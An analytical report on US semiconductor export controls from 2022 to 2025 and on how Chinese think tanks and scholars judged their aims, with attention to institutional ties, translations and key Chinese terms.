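# How Chinese think tanks and academics assessed US semiconductor export controls

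## The US chip rules of 2022 to 2025

Between October 2022 and September 2025, the United States issued a series of rules limiting China's access to advanced semiconductors, the chips that run modern artificial intelligence, and to the machines, software and expertise that chipmakers need. Analysts at Chinese think tanks and universities wrote a good deal about what the United States hoped to achieve and how China should respond. Their arguments draw on the details of the rules and the words US officials used to justify them.

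An export control is a legal requirement to obtain a government licence before sending particular goods, software or know-how abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls on chips. It keeps a list of controlled items (the Commerce Control List) and a list of foreign organisations (the Entity List). Officials review most applications to send advanced chips to China under a "presumption of denial", meaning they are expected to refuse. Under the foreign direct product rule, the bureau also claims authority over some goods that foreign companies make abroad using American technology, software or equipment, so US regulations can apply to a chip factory in Taiwan.

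### Why chips, and where the United States holds power

Developers train large AI models on thousands of chips that calculate in parallel and constantly exchange results. Training speed depends on how fast each chip calculates, how fast the chips pass data to one another, and how fast memory supplies them with data. US regulators have set limits on all three at one time or another.

American companies are strong at almost every stage of producing such chips. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, published soon after the first rule by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes four "chokepoints": AI chip design, chip design software, the machines that form circuits on silicon, and the components of those machines. By one brokerage's estimate, Nvidia alone accounted for 95 per cent of AI chip sales in China, helped by its programming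 platform, CUDA, which customers can leave only by solving many hard software problems themselves. Three US-based companies, Synopsys, Cadence and the Siemens-owned Mentor Graphics, dominate the market for design software. The United States shares the equipment stage with the Netherlands and Japan. *Where the Chips Fall*, a later CSIS guide to the rules, names the Dutch company ASML and the Japanese company Tokyo Electron alongside the American firms Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA.

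The first US rule obstructed China's efforts to buy the best AI chips, to get the software for designing its own, to buy the machines for manufacturing them, and to build those machines itself. CSIS reads this combination as deliberate, because a ban on chip sales alone would have sent Nvidia's Chinese customers to its Chinese competitors.

### Sullivan's speech and the rule of October 2022

President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, set out the policy publicly before there was a rule. At a summit on emerging technology on 16 September 2022, he dropped the "sliding scale" approach to export controls, under which the United States had been content to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. For foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, he said, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible" (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake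 Sullivan*, 2022).

Sullivan named computing, biotechnology and clean energy as three families of technology in which leadership was "a national security imperative". He said advances in computing drove both economic growth and military modernisation. He argued that the sanctions on Russia that year had shown export controls could be more than a preventive tool, and that the United States and its allies could use them as "a new strategic asset" to "impose costs on adversaries". He named Russia but not China in the passage on export controls, though elsewhere in the speech he spoke of a competitor "determined to overtake U.S. technological leadership".

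Biden officials described the limits of the policy as "small yard, high fence", meaning that the government would tightly control a few critical technologies and leave the rest of trade open. For chips, CSIS explains, this meant withholding the most advanced products while American firms kept selling China less advanced chips and tools.

The Commerce Department published the first rule on 7 October 2022. Its chip provisions covered processors that could perform at least 300 trillion operations a second and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, according to CSIS. Because a chip had to meet both thresholds, powerful chips for games consoles stayed on sale. The restrictions applied to any buyer in China, whether the army, a technology company or an American firm running a data centre there. A separate provision required a licence for certain goods bound for Chinese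 supercomputers. Another extended the licence requirement for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List to more goods made outside the United States.

For chip factories the department drew its line by generation. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the licence requirement covered plants in China making any of the following:

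- logic chips, the kind that calculate, with modern transistor designs at 16 or 14 nanometres or below (smaller numbers denote newer generations);
- DRAM, a computer's working memory, at 18 nanometres or less;
- NAND flash, used for storage, with 128 layers or more.

Licence applications for Chinese-owned plants faced a presumption of denial, while officials would consider those for foreign-owned plants case by case. The thresholds were close to the most advanced level Chinese chipmakers had reached. SMIC, China's most advanced maker of logic chips, had reached mass production at 14 nanometres only that year, eight years after Intel. The rule also required licences for items that would help China build its own chipmaking equipment.

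The rules restricted people as well as goods. "US persons", a legal category that includes American citizens, permanent residents and companies, needed a licence to support the development or production of advanced chips at plants in China. Chip plants rely on their suppliers' engineers for advice, troubleshooting and repairs, so the provision threatened output even from machines that Chinese firms already owned.

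The department gave its reasons in the rule itself, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The department argued that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions and logistics, run autonomous systems for radar and electronic warfare, design and test nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and monitor its own citizens without regard for their rights.

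The rule covered civilian buyers because of military-civil fusion, a Chinese state strategy for moving technology between civilian industry and the armed forces. Earlier US controls on support for weapons programmes generally applied only when an American knew that the work contributed to a prohibited use. The department reasoned that fusion made this hard to know and so weakened the controls. It therefore required a licence for this kind of support even when the American could not tell how the chips would ultimately be used. CSIS illustrates the difficulty with a case from 2015, when the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its high-end Xeon processors to Chinese military supercomputer centres, including one at the National University of Defense Technology. The university then obtained the banned processors through shell companies and used them to build new supercomputers.

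The rule contains a narrower and a broader formulation. In the narrower one, the department meant to limit China's ability to obtain advanced chips or develop AI "for uses that are contrary to U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". In the broader one, the ability to produce such chips "indigenously within China" would itself be contrary to those interests. Some Americans outside the government described the policy far more harshly. The think tank CSIS called the policy towards large parts of Chinese technology "strangling with an intent to kill".

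### Closing gaps, 2023 and 2024

Nvidia soon designed two chips for the Chinese market, the A800 and the H800, with link speeds of 400 and 300 gigabytes a second, below the rule's threshold of 600. In September 2023 Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC. SMIC lacked the newest lithography machines, so it used an older type and built up each fine pattern through several coarser exposures, a method that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had used earlier, as CSIS recounts.

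The Commerce Department revised the rule on 17 October 2023. It dropped the test of link speed altogether. From then on a chip needed a licence if it exceeded either the old performance threshold or a new limit on "performance density", which is computing power relative to the area of the chip. The second limit caught chips that were small, and so modest in total power, but as efficient as the best. Chips for consumer use were exempt, apart from a duty to notify the government about a few high-end gaming models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) also describes several measures against evasion:

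- Sellers needed a licence to supply the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, wherever in the world these operated.
- The licence requirement for chips now covered Macau and all 22 countries under a US arms embargo, China among them.
- Two Chinese developers of advanced chips went onto the Entity List with their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all.

The United States also restricted more types of chipmaking equipment. The Netherlands had agreed that March to restrict exports of the more advanced versions of the machines SMIC was using, and Japan adopted similar limits.

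Officials presented the revision as upkeep of the existing controls. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, said that the controls kept a "clear focus on military applications" and that the department was trying to minimise unintended effects on trade. She gave chip designers a blunter warning at a defence forum, in remarks that CSIS quotes. If a company redesigned a chip around a particular cut-off in a way that enabled China "to do AI", she said, "I'm going to control it the very next day".

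After a smaller update in April 2024, the Biden administration issued its last large package against China's own chip production on 2 December 2024. The main new target was high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips placed close to the processor. A fast processor sits idle if data reach it slowly, and high-bandwidth memory delivers data more than a hundred times faster than conventional memory (3.35 terabytes a second against 25 gigabytes, according to CSIS). Only three companies supplied the market in 2023, SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States, so the product was unusually easy to control. Chinese manufacturers had not yet mastered even the oldest version covered by the new rule, and Huawei relied on Samsung for the high-bandwidth memory in its leading AI processors.

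The package placed controls on 24 more types of manufacturing equipment and three types of software tool, and added 140 entries to the Entity List. The new entries included chip factories, toolmakers and, less commonly, investment companies that had backed Chinese chip projects. New foreign direct product rules extended US authority over equipment made abroad. Exporters also had to look out for physical links between restricted and unrestricted plants. SMIC had joined an advanced factory to an older one by a bridge with an overhead track for moving wafers, so that tools sold to the unrestricted plant could serve the restricted one.

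In 2024 the Commerce Department stated its aims more openly than it had in 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) gives the two "primary objectives" as slowing Chinese progress on advanced AI that could transform warfare and impairing the growth of "an indigenous semiconductor ecosystem", which in the department's view came at the expense of American and allied security. The announcement also uses the phrase "small yard, high fence", and Thea Kendler, the assistant secretary for export administration, said the rules would constrain China "without unduly interfering with the continuing trade of technology".

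### The rules of 2025 and what became of them

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule, which set terms for selling AI chips to most of the world. Eighteen close allies and partners could buy freely. In other countries, except the countries of concern, orders of up to roughly 1,700 advanced chips would need no licence. For larger orders, companies without a special trusted status would share a national ceiling of 50,000 chips, which their government could double by aligning its export controls and technology security with those of the United States. The rule also restricted the transfer of model weights, the numbers that an AI system learns in training and that are needed to run a copy, but only for the most advanced models whose developers keep the weights private.

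The official case for the rule rested on both security and commercial leadership. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warned that adversaries could use powerful AI for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and mass surveillance. Officials also wanted the world's AI to run on "American rails". The rule was meant to stop countries of concern from training advanced AI on chips sold abroad, while still allowing them access for general purposes "from telecommunications to banking".

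The AI Diffusion Rule never took effect as planned. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would repeal the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security argued that the rule would burden American companies and demote dozens of friendly countries to "second-tier status". The Commerce Department did not object to controls on China, and on the same day it warned industry about the risks of using Huawei's Ascend AI chips and of letting American chips train Chinese models.

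Formal repeal took another eighteen months. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, a rule of 19 November 2026 removed most of the Diffusion Rule and also required licences for chips bound for data centres anywhere in the world that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

The last major rule of the period concerned ownership. Until September 2025 the Entity List covered only the organisations it named, so a listed company could keep buying through an unlisted subsidiary. On 29 September the Bureau of Industry and Security announced in *Department of Commerce Expands Entity List to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025) that the same restrictions would automatically apply to any company at least 50 per cent owned by one or more listed entities. Exporters had to make further checks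 if a listed entity held a significant minority stake. Jeffrey Kessler, who headed the bureau, said the rule closed a loophole.

The affiliates rule was in force for about six weeks. President Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in Busan at the end of October, and Washington suspended the rule for a year from 10 November 2025 in exchange for Chinese commitments, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025). A year later the department extended the suspension by only two months, to 10 January 2027, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). China also extended the suspension of its own export controls on 16 American entities by two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). By then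 the Trump administration had also decided to allow some sales of Nvidia chips to China.

Chinese analysts had to work out what the rules were for and how China should respond. The purpose was open to question because US officials consistently tied the rules to weapons and surveillance but also spoke of the largest possible lead and of impairing a Chinese chip industry.

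## The institutions and how much their writings show

Outsiders rely mostly on published work to learn what Chinese experts thought of the chip rules. Tanner Greer, director of the Center for Strategic Translation, which translates and annotates Chinese documents, explains why in City Journal's *Parsing China*: foreigners cannot enter most archives in China, officials no longer grant interviews, and even visas are hard to get. How useful a text is as evidence depends on the author's employer, where the text was published, and its intended readers.

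### Who employs the analysts

China has more than 1,900 active think tanks. *Whispering Advice, Roaring Praises* (Grünberg and Stec, 2024), a study from the German research institute MERICS, sorts them by their closeness to the state. "Official" think tanks, which are units of a party or government body, have the most direct influence on policy and the least freedom. "Semi-official" ones belong to a university or another public organisation, which oversees them but gives them more discretion over research. "Civil" think tanks have no such parent organisation, but a government unit or an official federation still reviews their activities. The institutions whose analysts wrote about the chip rules all have a public parent organisation.

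The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), in Beijing, belongs to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. Chinese media rarely mention the tie, but a 2009 article in Liaowang, a magazine of the state news agency Xinhua, described CICIR as "subordinate" to the ministry, according to *Profile of MSS-Affiliated PRC Foreign Policy Think Tank CICIR* (2011), by the US government's Open Source Center. CICIR's website said that it submitted its research to "relevant government departments" and took on government commissions. Geng Huichang, CICIR's president in the early 1990s, became minister of state security in 2007. Some claims about CICIR, such as that it compiles restricted bulletins for officials, come from a Hong Kong magazine that the Open Source Center considered prone to sensationalism.

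The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) answers to the State Council, China's cabinet. Grünberg and Stec compare it to an entire university and find that its size and academic character give its researchers more room to discuss political subjects than those at most Chinese organisations have. An article by one CASS scholar is therefore weak evidence of the academy's position. A joint publication is stronger evidence. For example, two CASS institutes issued a list of ten global risks for China in January 2022, which included "targeted decoupling of supply chains".

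The Shanghai Institutes for International Studies (SIIS) comes under the city of Shanghai. Mokry (2025), in *Do China's Foreign Policy Experts Matter?*, classes it as "relatively distant" from the central state. It does commissioned research, but its ties to national bodies are largely informal. Its leaders rarely sit on government advisory groups, and it usually meets central officials only at lower-level seminars.

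The other analysts work at universities. Tsinghua, in Beijing, has the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) and an institute for the international governance of AI. Peking University has the Institute of International and Strategic Studies (IISS). In Shanghai, Fudan has centres for American studies and for AI governance, and Tongji University has scholars who write on the subject. A university's party committee can intervene in such centres. At Renmin University in Beijing, the committee can veto a think tank's activities and start disciplinary proceedings, though Grünberg and Stec doubt that it much affects daily management or the choice of topics.

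For the universities, most of the evidence of access to policymakers concerns individuals. Wang Jisi, the president of IISS, played a crucial part in developing President Hu Jintao's theory of China's "peaceful rise" while working at the Central Party School, according to China-US Focus. Zhou Bo, a senior fellow at Tsinghua's CISS, is a former senior colonel in the Chinese army. Feng Yujun directed CICIR's institute of Russian studies in 2011 and had become a deputy dean at Fudan by 2024. Wu (2025), in *Think Tanks in China's Foreign Policymaking*, finds that personal networks matter alongside institutional channels, so an author's current employer is only a rough guide to who reads their advice.

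The Communist Party's central foreign affairs office supervises the whole system of foreign-policy advice, and Wu calls many of the organisations that look academic or non-governmental "white gloves" of the party-state. Wu says they have "guided autonomy", meaning they can supply background on foreign countries and propose specific policies but have little political freedom.

### What a journal article can show

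A text might be evidence of what its author privately thinks, what the Chinese government intends, or what Chinese institutions want an audience to hear. A long journal article is the best public source for an analyst's reasoning because it sets out the steps and cites its evidence. But it represents only the author's position, which readers easily forget when the journal belongs to a well-connected institute.

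CICIR publishes a monthly journal, *Xiandai Guoji Guanxi* ("Contemporary International Relations"). Its first issue of 2024 included Liu (2024), *拜登政府对华科技战略的梯次化特点* ("The tiered character of the Biden administration's technology strategy towards China"), which argues that Biden's team ranked technologies by importance and pressed China hardest on the top tier. The author's note on the first page identifies Liu Jin as a doctoral student at Nankai University and lists no post at CICIR, so the paper is not good evidence of CICIR's views or of thinking at the Ministry of State Security.

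The journal regularly publishes outside authors. The Open Source Center reviewed the issues from June 2009 to December 2010 and found that CICIR's own researchers had written only 26 per cent of the articles, while scholars from prominent universities and other think tanks had written 36 per cent. The count is old, but the journal was still publishing outside authors in 2022, when it ran an article by Shen Yi and Mo Fei of Fudan, which Liu cites.

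Liu's article shows that editors at a state security think tank considered the argument fit to print, which is useful evidence of the range of acceptable opinion. It is weaker evidence of Liu's private views, especially where it follows official language. Liu cites Xi Jinping's assurance that China has no intention of replacing the United States and closes with the "great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation", a standard party goal. The National Social Science Fund, a state body, also supported Liu's work, and Mokry found that the fund's calls for proposals used increasingly ideological language after 2016. An author in that position might include such passages out of conviction or prudence, and readers can't tell which from the text alone.

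### Quick commentary, op-eds and interviews

Institutes also publish short comments soon after an event, often on WeChat, the Chinese messaging and publishing app. These comments record first reactions and may not be an agreed position, even when they carry the institute's name. When SIIS gathered its experts on 14 October 2022 to discuss the new US National Security Strategy, one saw little new in it, while another thought some of its new wording deserved attention.

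English-language op-eds are better evidence of public messaging. Grünberg and Stec report that Beijing expects think tanks to keep to the official position when they address foreigners, though not to repeat it word for word. They consider a text more likely to be deliberate messaging if it appears in a foreign language or on a foreign platform. After Xi said in a November 2018 speech that protectionism was forcing China onto "the road of self-reliance", Chinese government outlets removed every use of "self-reliance" from their international editions, according to CSIS's *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War*.

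An op-ed can still be sincere. The obvious check is whether the same author argues the same thing in Chinese, and it matters most for statements in favour of cooperation. Interviews need similar care. An unexpected question may draw out something a prepared text would leave out, but the interviewer chooses the questions and an editor usually chooses which answers to print.

### Translations of American reports

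On 12 March 2025, Peking University's IISS published a Chinese translation of the CSIS guide *Where the Chips Fall* in its digest of foreign think-tank opinion. The translation, Harithas and Schumacher's *美国政府 2022 年至 2024 年的芯片出口管制* (2025) ("The US government's chip export controls, 2022 to 2024"), has a section headed "Deliberate strangling" (蓄意扼杀), which describes a series of restrictions meant to trap China in a technological dead end. Quoted without mention of CSIS, these phrases would look like Peking University's own view of American motives.

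The verdict is American and comes from the CSIS original, where the heading was "Strangling with Intent" and the dead end was a "technological cul-de-sac". IISS gives its own view only in a short editor's note, where its one real judgement is that the United States is trying to use chip controls to curb the momentum of Chinese AI. The rest of the note introduces the article and recommends it for reference. Gui Yongtao, one of the two people who checked the translation, has also published on American economic pressure. Gui's *Moving toward decoupling and collective resilience?* (2022) is a better source for Gui's own opinions.

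IISS labels its Chinese translation of the CSIS text an abridgement, and some of the cuts spare Chinese companies embarrassment. The translators left out that Chinese corporate structures are often opaque, that there was evidence of stockpiling in China, and that Chinese manufacturers had not yet mastered an older type of high-bandwidth memory. CSIS wrote that investigative reports had "exposed" large-scale chip smuggling, but the translators wrote only that some reports "hold" that it exists. However, they also cut Gina Raimondo's warning to chip designers, which a critic of the United States could have used, and kept the story of SMIC's wafer bridge. Political caution may explain some of the changes, but others were made simply to shorten the text.

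Some translations go straight to officials. In August 2025 CCID, a think tank that serves China's industry ministry, translated an assessment of US economic policy by the American research organisation RAND. The last page of CCID's *美国对华经济政策实施效果研究* (2025) ("A study of the effects of US economic policy towards China") lists the recipients, including the ministry's leaders, all its departments and local industry authorities. The translator's note summarises RAND's findings on tariffs, including their cost to American companies and consumers. The note omits RAND's finding that the chip controls had a marked effect, with China's semiconductor imports falling by 16 per cent in 2023 and those from the United States 52 per cent below their 2021 peak. That finding appears in the body of the translation, so officials who read only the note would miss it.

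### Advice that outsiders cannot read

Internal reports should be the best evidence of private judgement, since the people writing them have less reason to adjust what they say for the public. According to Grünberg and Stec, think tanks submit reports and leaders write comments on them, known as *pishi*, which may give guidance, settle a decision or ask for further research. Think tanks compete for these comments, and 29 "national high-end think tanks" can have their work passed to the top leadership.

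Outsiders see internal reports only when they leak. *China's think tanks* (Lee 2020) recounts that in 2020 the press learned of an internal CICIR report warning that China faced a wave of hostility after the coronavirus outbreak, which could tip relations with the United States into confrontation. Even a leaked report shows only what the leadership was told, not whether they agreed.

### Limits on public dissent

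A frank assessment can be deleted after publication, as happened at Peking University eight months before the first chip rule. On 30 January 2022 the university's IISS published a report of about 7,600 characters on its WeChat account. A team under Wang Jisi had compared China and the United States in information technology, AI and aerospace, and concluded that both countries would suffer if their technology sectors separated and that China would probably lose more. According to The China Project's *Why did a Peking University paper on China's tech deficiencies get deleted?*, the report also stated that 88 per cent of Chinese people who went to the United States to study AI found jobs there after graduating, while only 10 per cent returned.

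The report disappeared within the week, after media in Hong Kong, Taiwan and the United States had covered it, according to Asia Times (2022). WeChat showed a message that the author had deleted it, and the institute gave no reason, according to the South China Morning Post's *US-China tech war* (2022). Denis Simon, a specialist on Chinese science policy at Duke University, made a reasonable guess when he told Science that the motive was probably political, because a Peking University report admitting Chinese weakness looked bad.

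Chinese publications can sometimes discuss weakness openly. In 2018 Science and Technology Daily, the science ministry's newspaper, ran a series on 35 technologies for which China depended on foreign suppliers, including seven directly related to semiconductors. Perhaps the difference was that the newspaper was identifying problems for the state to solve, while the IISS team questioned how far China could succeed. Foreign headlines probably also made matters worse for the IISS team.

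Grünberg and Stec suggest three explanations when a Chinese expert publicly departs from the official line. The expert may be brave. The authorities may tolerate the criticism because it is useful, for instance by encouraging foreign governments to hope for a policy change. Or the authorities may have arranged it, letting a friendly critic complain about small things so that readers will believe the critic on large ones. Outsiders can seldom tell which explanation applies.

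Because of these pressures, an analyst's admission that the chip controls hurt China deserves more weight than a prediction that they will fail. Admitting harm is risky, whereas predicting failure is safe enough that an analyst might do it regardless of the evidence.

### How translators choose

Most English-speaking readers meet Chinese analysts through a few translation projects, none of which offers a random sample. Interpret: China, which is run from CSIS, considers the organisational and governmental affiliations of the author and publisher when it selects documents. Thomas des Garets Geddes, who founded the newsletter Sinification, says it aims to show the world as China's "establishment intellectuals" see it. Sinocism, Bill Bishop's newsletter, and ChinaTalk, which covers technology and policy, also choose what they think will interest their readers. These are sensible ways to find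 important texts, but they favour prominent people and striking arguments, so readers cannot count translations to work out what share of Chinese experts holds a view.

Excerpts can also mislead readers about when a text was written. In autumn 2022 ChinaTalk published des Garets Geddes's translation of passages from a report on American semiconductor policy by Shen and Mo at Fudan. They had apparently finished it in September, before the October rule. The translator points this out in the introduction, but anyone who skipped it could mistake the passages for a response to the rule. The translator also mentions that Shen has almost two million followers on the social network Weibo, and has written about being interrogated by the FBI and losing a US visa in 2018. Both facts help readers judge how far Shen writes as a scholar and how far as a public commentator.

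Descriptions of an institution can also mislead readers. For example, Interpret: China describes the publisher of CICIR's journal as a top think tank under the Ministry of State Security, with "significant influence" on the leadership's foreign policy thinking.

The note from Interpret: China may describe the institute accurately, but if it appeared above an article like Liu's, readers would mistake a doctoral student for an insider.

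### Whether the experts influence policy

Mokry finds that whether Chinese experts' ideas enter official foreign policy depends on how close the experts are to the state and how strongly the state signals, through funding, policy documents and leaders' speeches, that it wants their advice. Strong demand can make up for a lack of closeness to the state. From 2015 the Party sought more from think tanks and raised their budgets. During that period, analysts at SIIS and a similar institute in Guangdong influenced the government's growing emphasis on reforming global economic governance. They diagnosed the existing system's faults and proposed changes to it.

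University scholars had the opposite experience. Between 2013 and 2016 they had generous funding and a fairly open academic climate. After Xi's 2016 speech on ideological work in universities, investigations and dismissals increased, and the authorities tightened the rules on foreign travel, meetings with foreigners and publication. Even so, Mokry finds that a few scholars with strong official connections helped shape the idea that China should launch new international initiatives.

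Wu's account leaves less room for initiative from below, but the two accounts are compatible. Experts can have little freedom to oppose the Party and still provide ideas that it adopts. Neither account establishes how much the analysts influenced chip policy. Mokry traces ideas from expert debate into official rhetoric, a method that works best when the experts spoke first. Xi was already calling for self-reliance in chips in 2018. An analyst who recommended it after the 2022 rule was repeating existing policy, so the match is not evidence of influence. A specific proposal that appeared in an analyst's work before it appeared in government policy would be much stronger evidence.

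## Three readings of what the rules were for

Chinese accounts of what the United States wanted from the chip rules fall into three broad readings:

- The rules are a targeted security measure. They aim only at military or other specified security uses, and civilian harm is a side effect.
- The rules are selective suppression. They aim to hold back China's advanced chips and AI as such, while other trade continues.
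- The rules are comprehensive containment. They are one instrument for limiting China's overall rise.

The three readings differ over what the United States intends. The amount of damage the controls cause does not show which reading is right, because a narrow security measure can still ruin civilian companies and an attempt at containment can fail.

Even a sincere security motive can lead to selective suppression. In *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* (2026), the American consultant Paul Triolo reports US officials' argument that the first country to build AI far beyond human ability will gain a decisive military advantage. An official who believes this has a security reason to hold back all advanced Chinese AI, including systems that only banks and hospitals use. Such a policy still counts as selective suppression because it targets the technology itself rather than a particular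 use.

Selective suppression and comprehensive containment can also produce much the same chip rules, because a government that wanted to limit China's overall rise might well start with advanced chips. Evidence that distinguishes the two readings has to come largely from other policies, such as tariffs, visas and diplomacy with third countries.

### What one would expect to see

Each reading, if true, should leave traces in six features of US policy.

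| Feature | Targeted security measure | Selective suppression | Comprehensive containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical thresholds | Follow the needs of particular weapons or surveillance systems | Stay near the frontier and move when Chinese firms find a way round | Fall low, or reach goods with little bearing on advanced computing |
| Civilian exemptions | Buyers who can prove a civilian use get licences | Phones, cars and games stay free, but civilian AI does not | Few, and fewer over time |
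| Older chips | Trade stays open unless the buyer is military | Trade stays open, apart from tools that also serve advanced plants | Controls or other measures squeeze these too |
| Limits on people | Americans may not help military projects | Americans may not help any advanced chip plant | Limits spread to research and study in general |
| Pressure on allies | Washington asks them to match a short military list | Washington asks them to match its controls on advanced chips and tools | Washington asks them to loosen their economic ties with China |
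| Ordinary trade | Continues | Continues | Shrinks across many sectors |

The thresholds are the clearest evidence against the narrowest reading. The 2022 rule treated logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres as advanced. Triolo points out that nobody in the industry saw them that way even then, when the leading producers were working at 7 and 5 nanometres. The Commerce Department changed its limits in October 2023 because Nvidia had designed chips to fit under them. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia, AMD and Intel that they would need licences for chips it had previously let them sell. These included Nvidia's H20, which met the 2023 limits but turned out to be well suited to inference, the running of AI models after training. Triolo attributes each change to a chip's usefulness for AI, not to a discovery about a Chinese weapon.

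Defenders of the targeted reading can answer that the rules cover civilian companies because of military-civil fusion, as the department argues. But that does not explain why the department also set out in 2024 to impair an indigenous Chinese chip industry.

The evidence on civilian exemptions is mixed. The 2023 rules exempted consumer chips, which a policy of comprehensive containment would not need to do. Yet Liu reports that Nvidia had to withdraw the RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, from the Chinese market. That case is less clear-cut than Liu suggests, because the card is also powerful enough to run AI models.

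The best evidence against comprehensive containment is that the United States still allowed ordinary trade and sales of older chips. In *美國科技制裁對中國軍事發展的影響* ("The effect of US technology sanctions on China's military development"), Hsieh and Chai, two researchers at Taiwan's Institute for National Defense and Security Research, observe that Washington sealed off a few selected fields but still allowed trade in low-end and mid-range technology. Qin and Jiang (2023), both of Fudan, explain this in a way that fits the containment reading. Their paper, *拜登政府对华技术地缘政治竞争* ("The Biden administration's techno-geopolitical competition with China"), describes a blockade at the high end combined with substitution at the low end, meaning that the United States tries to move simpler production to China's neighbours. If they are right, the gaps in the export rules are weak evidence against containment, because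 a separate policy targets the low-end production that the rules leave out.

American tariffs suggest that Washington's aim was broader than chips. In *U.S. Technology Competition with China and China's Countermeasures*, two Chinese economists note that the tariffs fell hardest on technology-intensive goods such as medical devices, biopharmaceuticals and new materials, mainly in industries named in Beijing's "Made in China 2025" plan. Few of these goods have much to do with AI.

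The 2022 rule's limits on people closely match selective suppression, because they applied whether or not an advanced chip plant served the army. Broader limits came through other policies. Zhao and Chen (2026), in *大国竞争下美国科技人才政策的重塑及其影响* ("The reshaping of US policy on scientific talent under great-power competition and its effects"), describe tighter visa and immigration rules and less joint research, but they still expect "openness with boundaries" rather than a complete break.

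US pressure on allies is weak evidence for any one reading, because under all of them Washington would have to recruit the Netherlands and Japan, whose toolmakers could otherwise replace American ones. What Washington asked for and what it allowed are more informative. Zhao Minghao (2023), in *地缘技术视角下的美国对华芯片遏压* ("US chip containment against China from a geo-technological perspective"), notes that Samsung and TSMC received one-year waivers from the 2022 rule and that the Biden administration was preparing to extend them. Waivers for foreign companies make sense if the target was China's own advanced production. However, Zhao also notes that Japan's July 2023 controls, which covered 23 types of equipment and products, might affect Chinese production of mid-range and low-end chips.

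Tang Xinhua of Tsinghua, in *联盟与枢纽* ("Alliances and hubs", 2023), describes the aim of American alliance policy more broadly. Tang holds that the main goal of the "economic security" strategy is to weaken China's technological and economic ties with other countries in its region. The argument starts from the declarations of the May 2023 G7 summit, not from the chip rules.

Taken alone, the chip rules fit selective suppression best. An analyst who argues for comprehensive containment has to show that the chip rules are part of a single plan that also includes tariffs, visas and alliances.

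### What the Chinese words mean

Translation into English can make an author seem to hold a different reading. *Ezhi* (遏制) is the usual Chinese word for containment in the Cold War sense, but it is also an everyday verb for curbing something, such as inflation or an epidemic, so its object matters more than the verb itself. Liu Shengxiang and Li Yunpeng (2023), in *制裁、脱钩与极限施压* ("Sanctions, decoupling and extreme pressure"), write that US policy aims to guard against and *ezhi* "China's development". Han and Xiong (2024), in *美国关键和新兴技术出口管制政策走向研判与对策研究* ("US export controls on critical and emerging technologies: likely direction and responses"), make a much narrower claim, that the United States is using *ezhi* against "China's scientific and technological development". They also call this *ezhi* "all-round", referring to the range of American tools rather than targets, though in English the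 phrase sounds like comprehensive containment.

*Eya* (遏压) combines the first character of *ezhi* with a character meaning "press down". It has no settled English equivalent, and the journal that published Zhao's article translated it in two ways. Zhao's Chinese abstract uses the same phrase throughout for American pressure on chips. The English abstract uses "chip containment" in the title and when describing what Washington is doing, but "chip suppression" in the sentence about the obstacles it faces. Someone reading only the English might think Zhao was describing two policies, one broad and one narrower.

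The Chinese wording does not settle the matter either. In the conclusion, Zhao calls technology the core of America's strategic *ezhi* of China and reserves *eya* for chips, as though *ezhi* were the larger policy. But an earlier heading in the same article uses "strategic *eya*". Zhao's argument, rather than the choice of term, places the chip rules within a wider strategy.

Translators usually render *daya* (打压), literally "strike and press down", as "suppress" or "crack down on". The word describes rough treatment but does not specify its final aim. Before the first chip rule, Zhu and Ni wrote in *拜登政府对华战略竞争的态势与困境* ("The state and the difficulties of the Biden administration's strategic competition with China") of *duoyuan daya* by the United States, which is "wide-ranging suppression" in the English version on Interpret: China. *Duoyuan* means "of many kinds", so Zhu and Ni were describing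 varied methods, whereas the English could equally mean that the United States was suppressing many different things.

Near-synonyms add to the confusion. Peking University's note on Harithas and Schumacher's CSIS guide to the chip rules uses a different *ezhi* (扼制), which sounds exactly like the word for containment. Its first character means to grip or throttle, and the note applies it to the momentum of Chinese AI. Zhu and Ling (2025), in *从特朗普 1.0 到特朗普 2.0* ("From Trump 1.0 to Trump 2.0"), prefer *yazhi* (压制), "hold down". They write that the United States has been trying to hold down China's high-technology development to keep its own lead, which is close to the definition of selective suppression.

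The last term, *tuogou* (脱钩), means "unhook" and is the standard translation of "decoupling". Chinese authors apply it to anything from a whole economy to a single industry, though American readers may take it to mean a general end to trade. In *拜登政府的芯片产业政策* ("The Biden administration's chip industry policy"), the economists Zhang and Tang (2023) foresee a "deep technological decoupling" in chips alone. They describe a shift under Biden from "full decoupling" towards "small yard, high fence", which they treat as a narrower continuation of decoupling. One of their headings calls the new policy a "small yard, high fence" form of decoupling.

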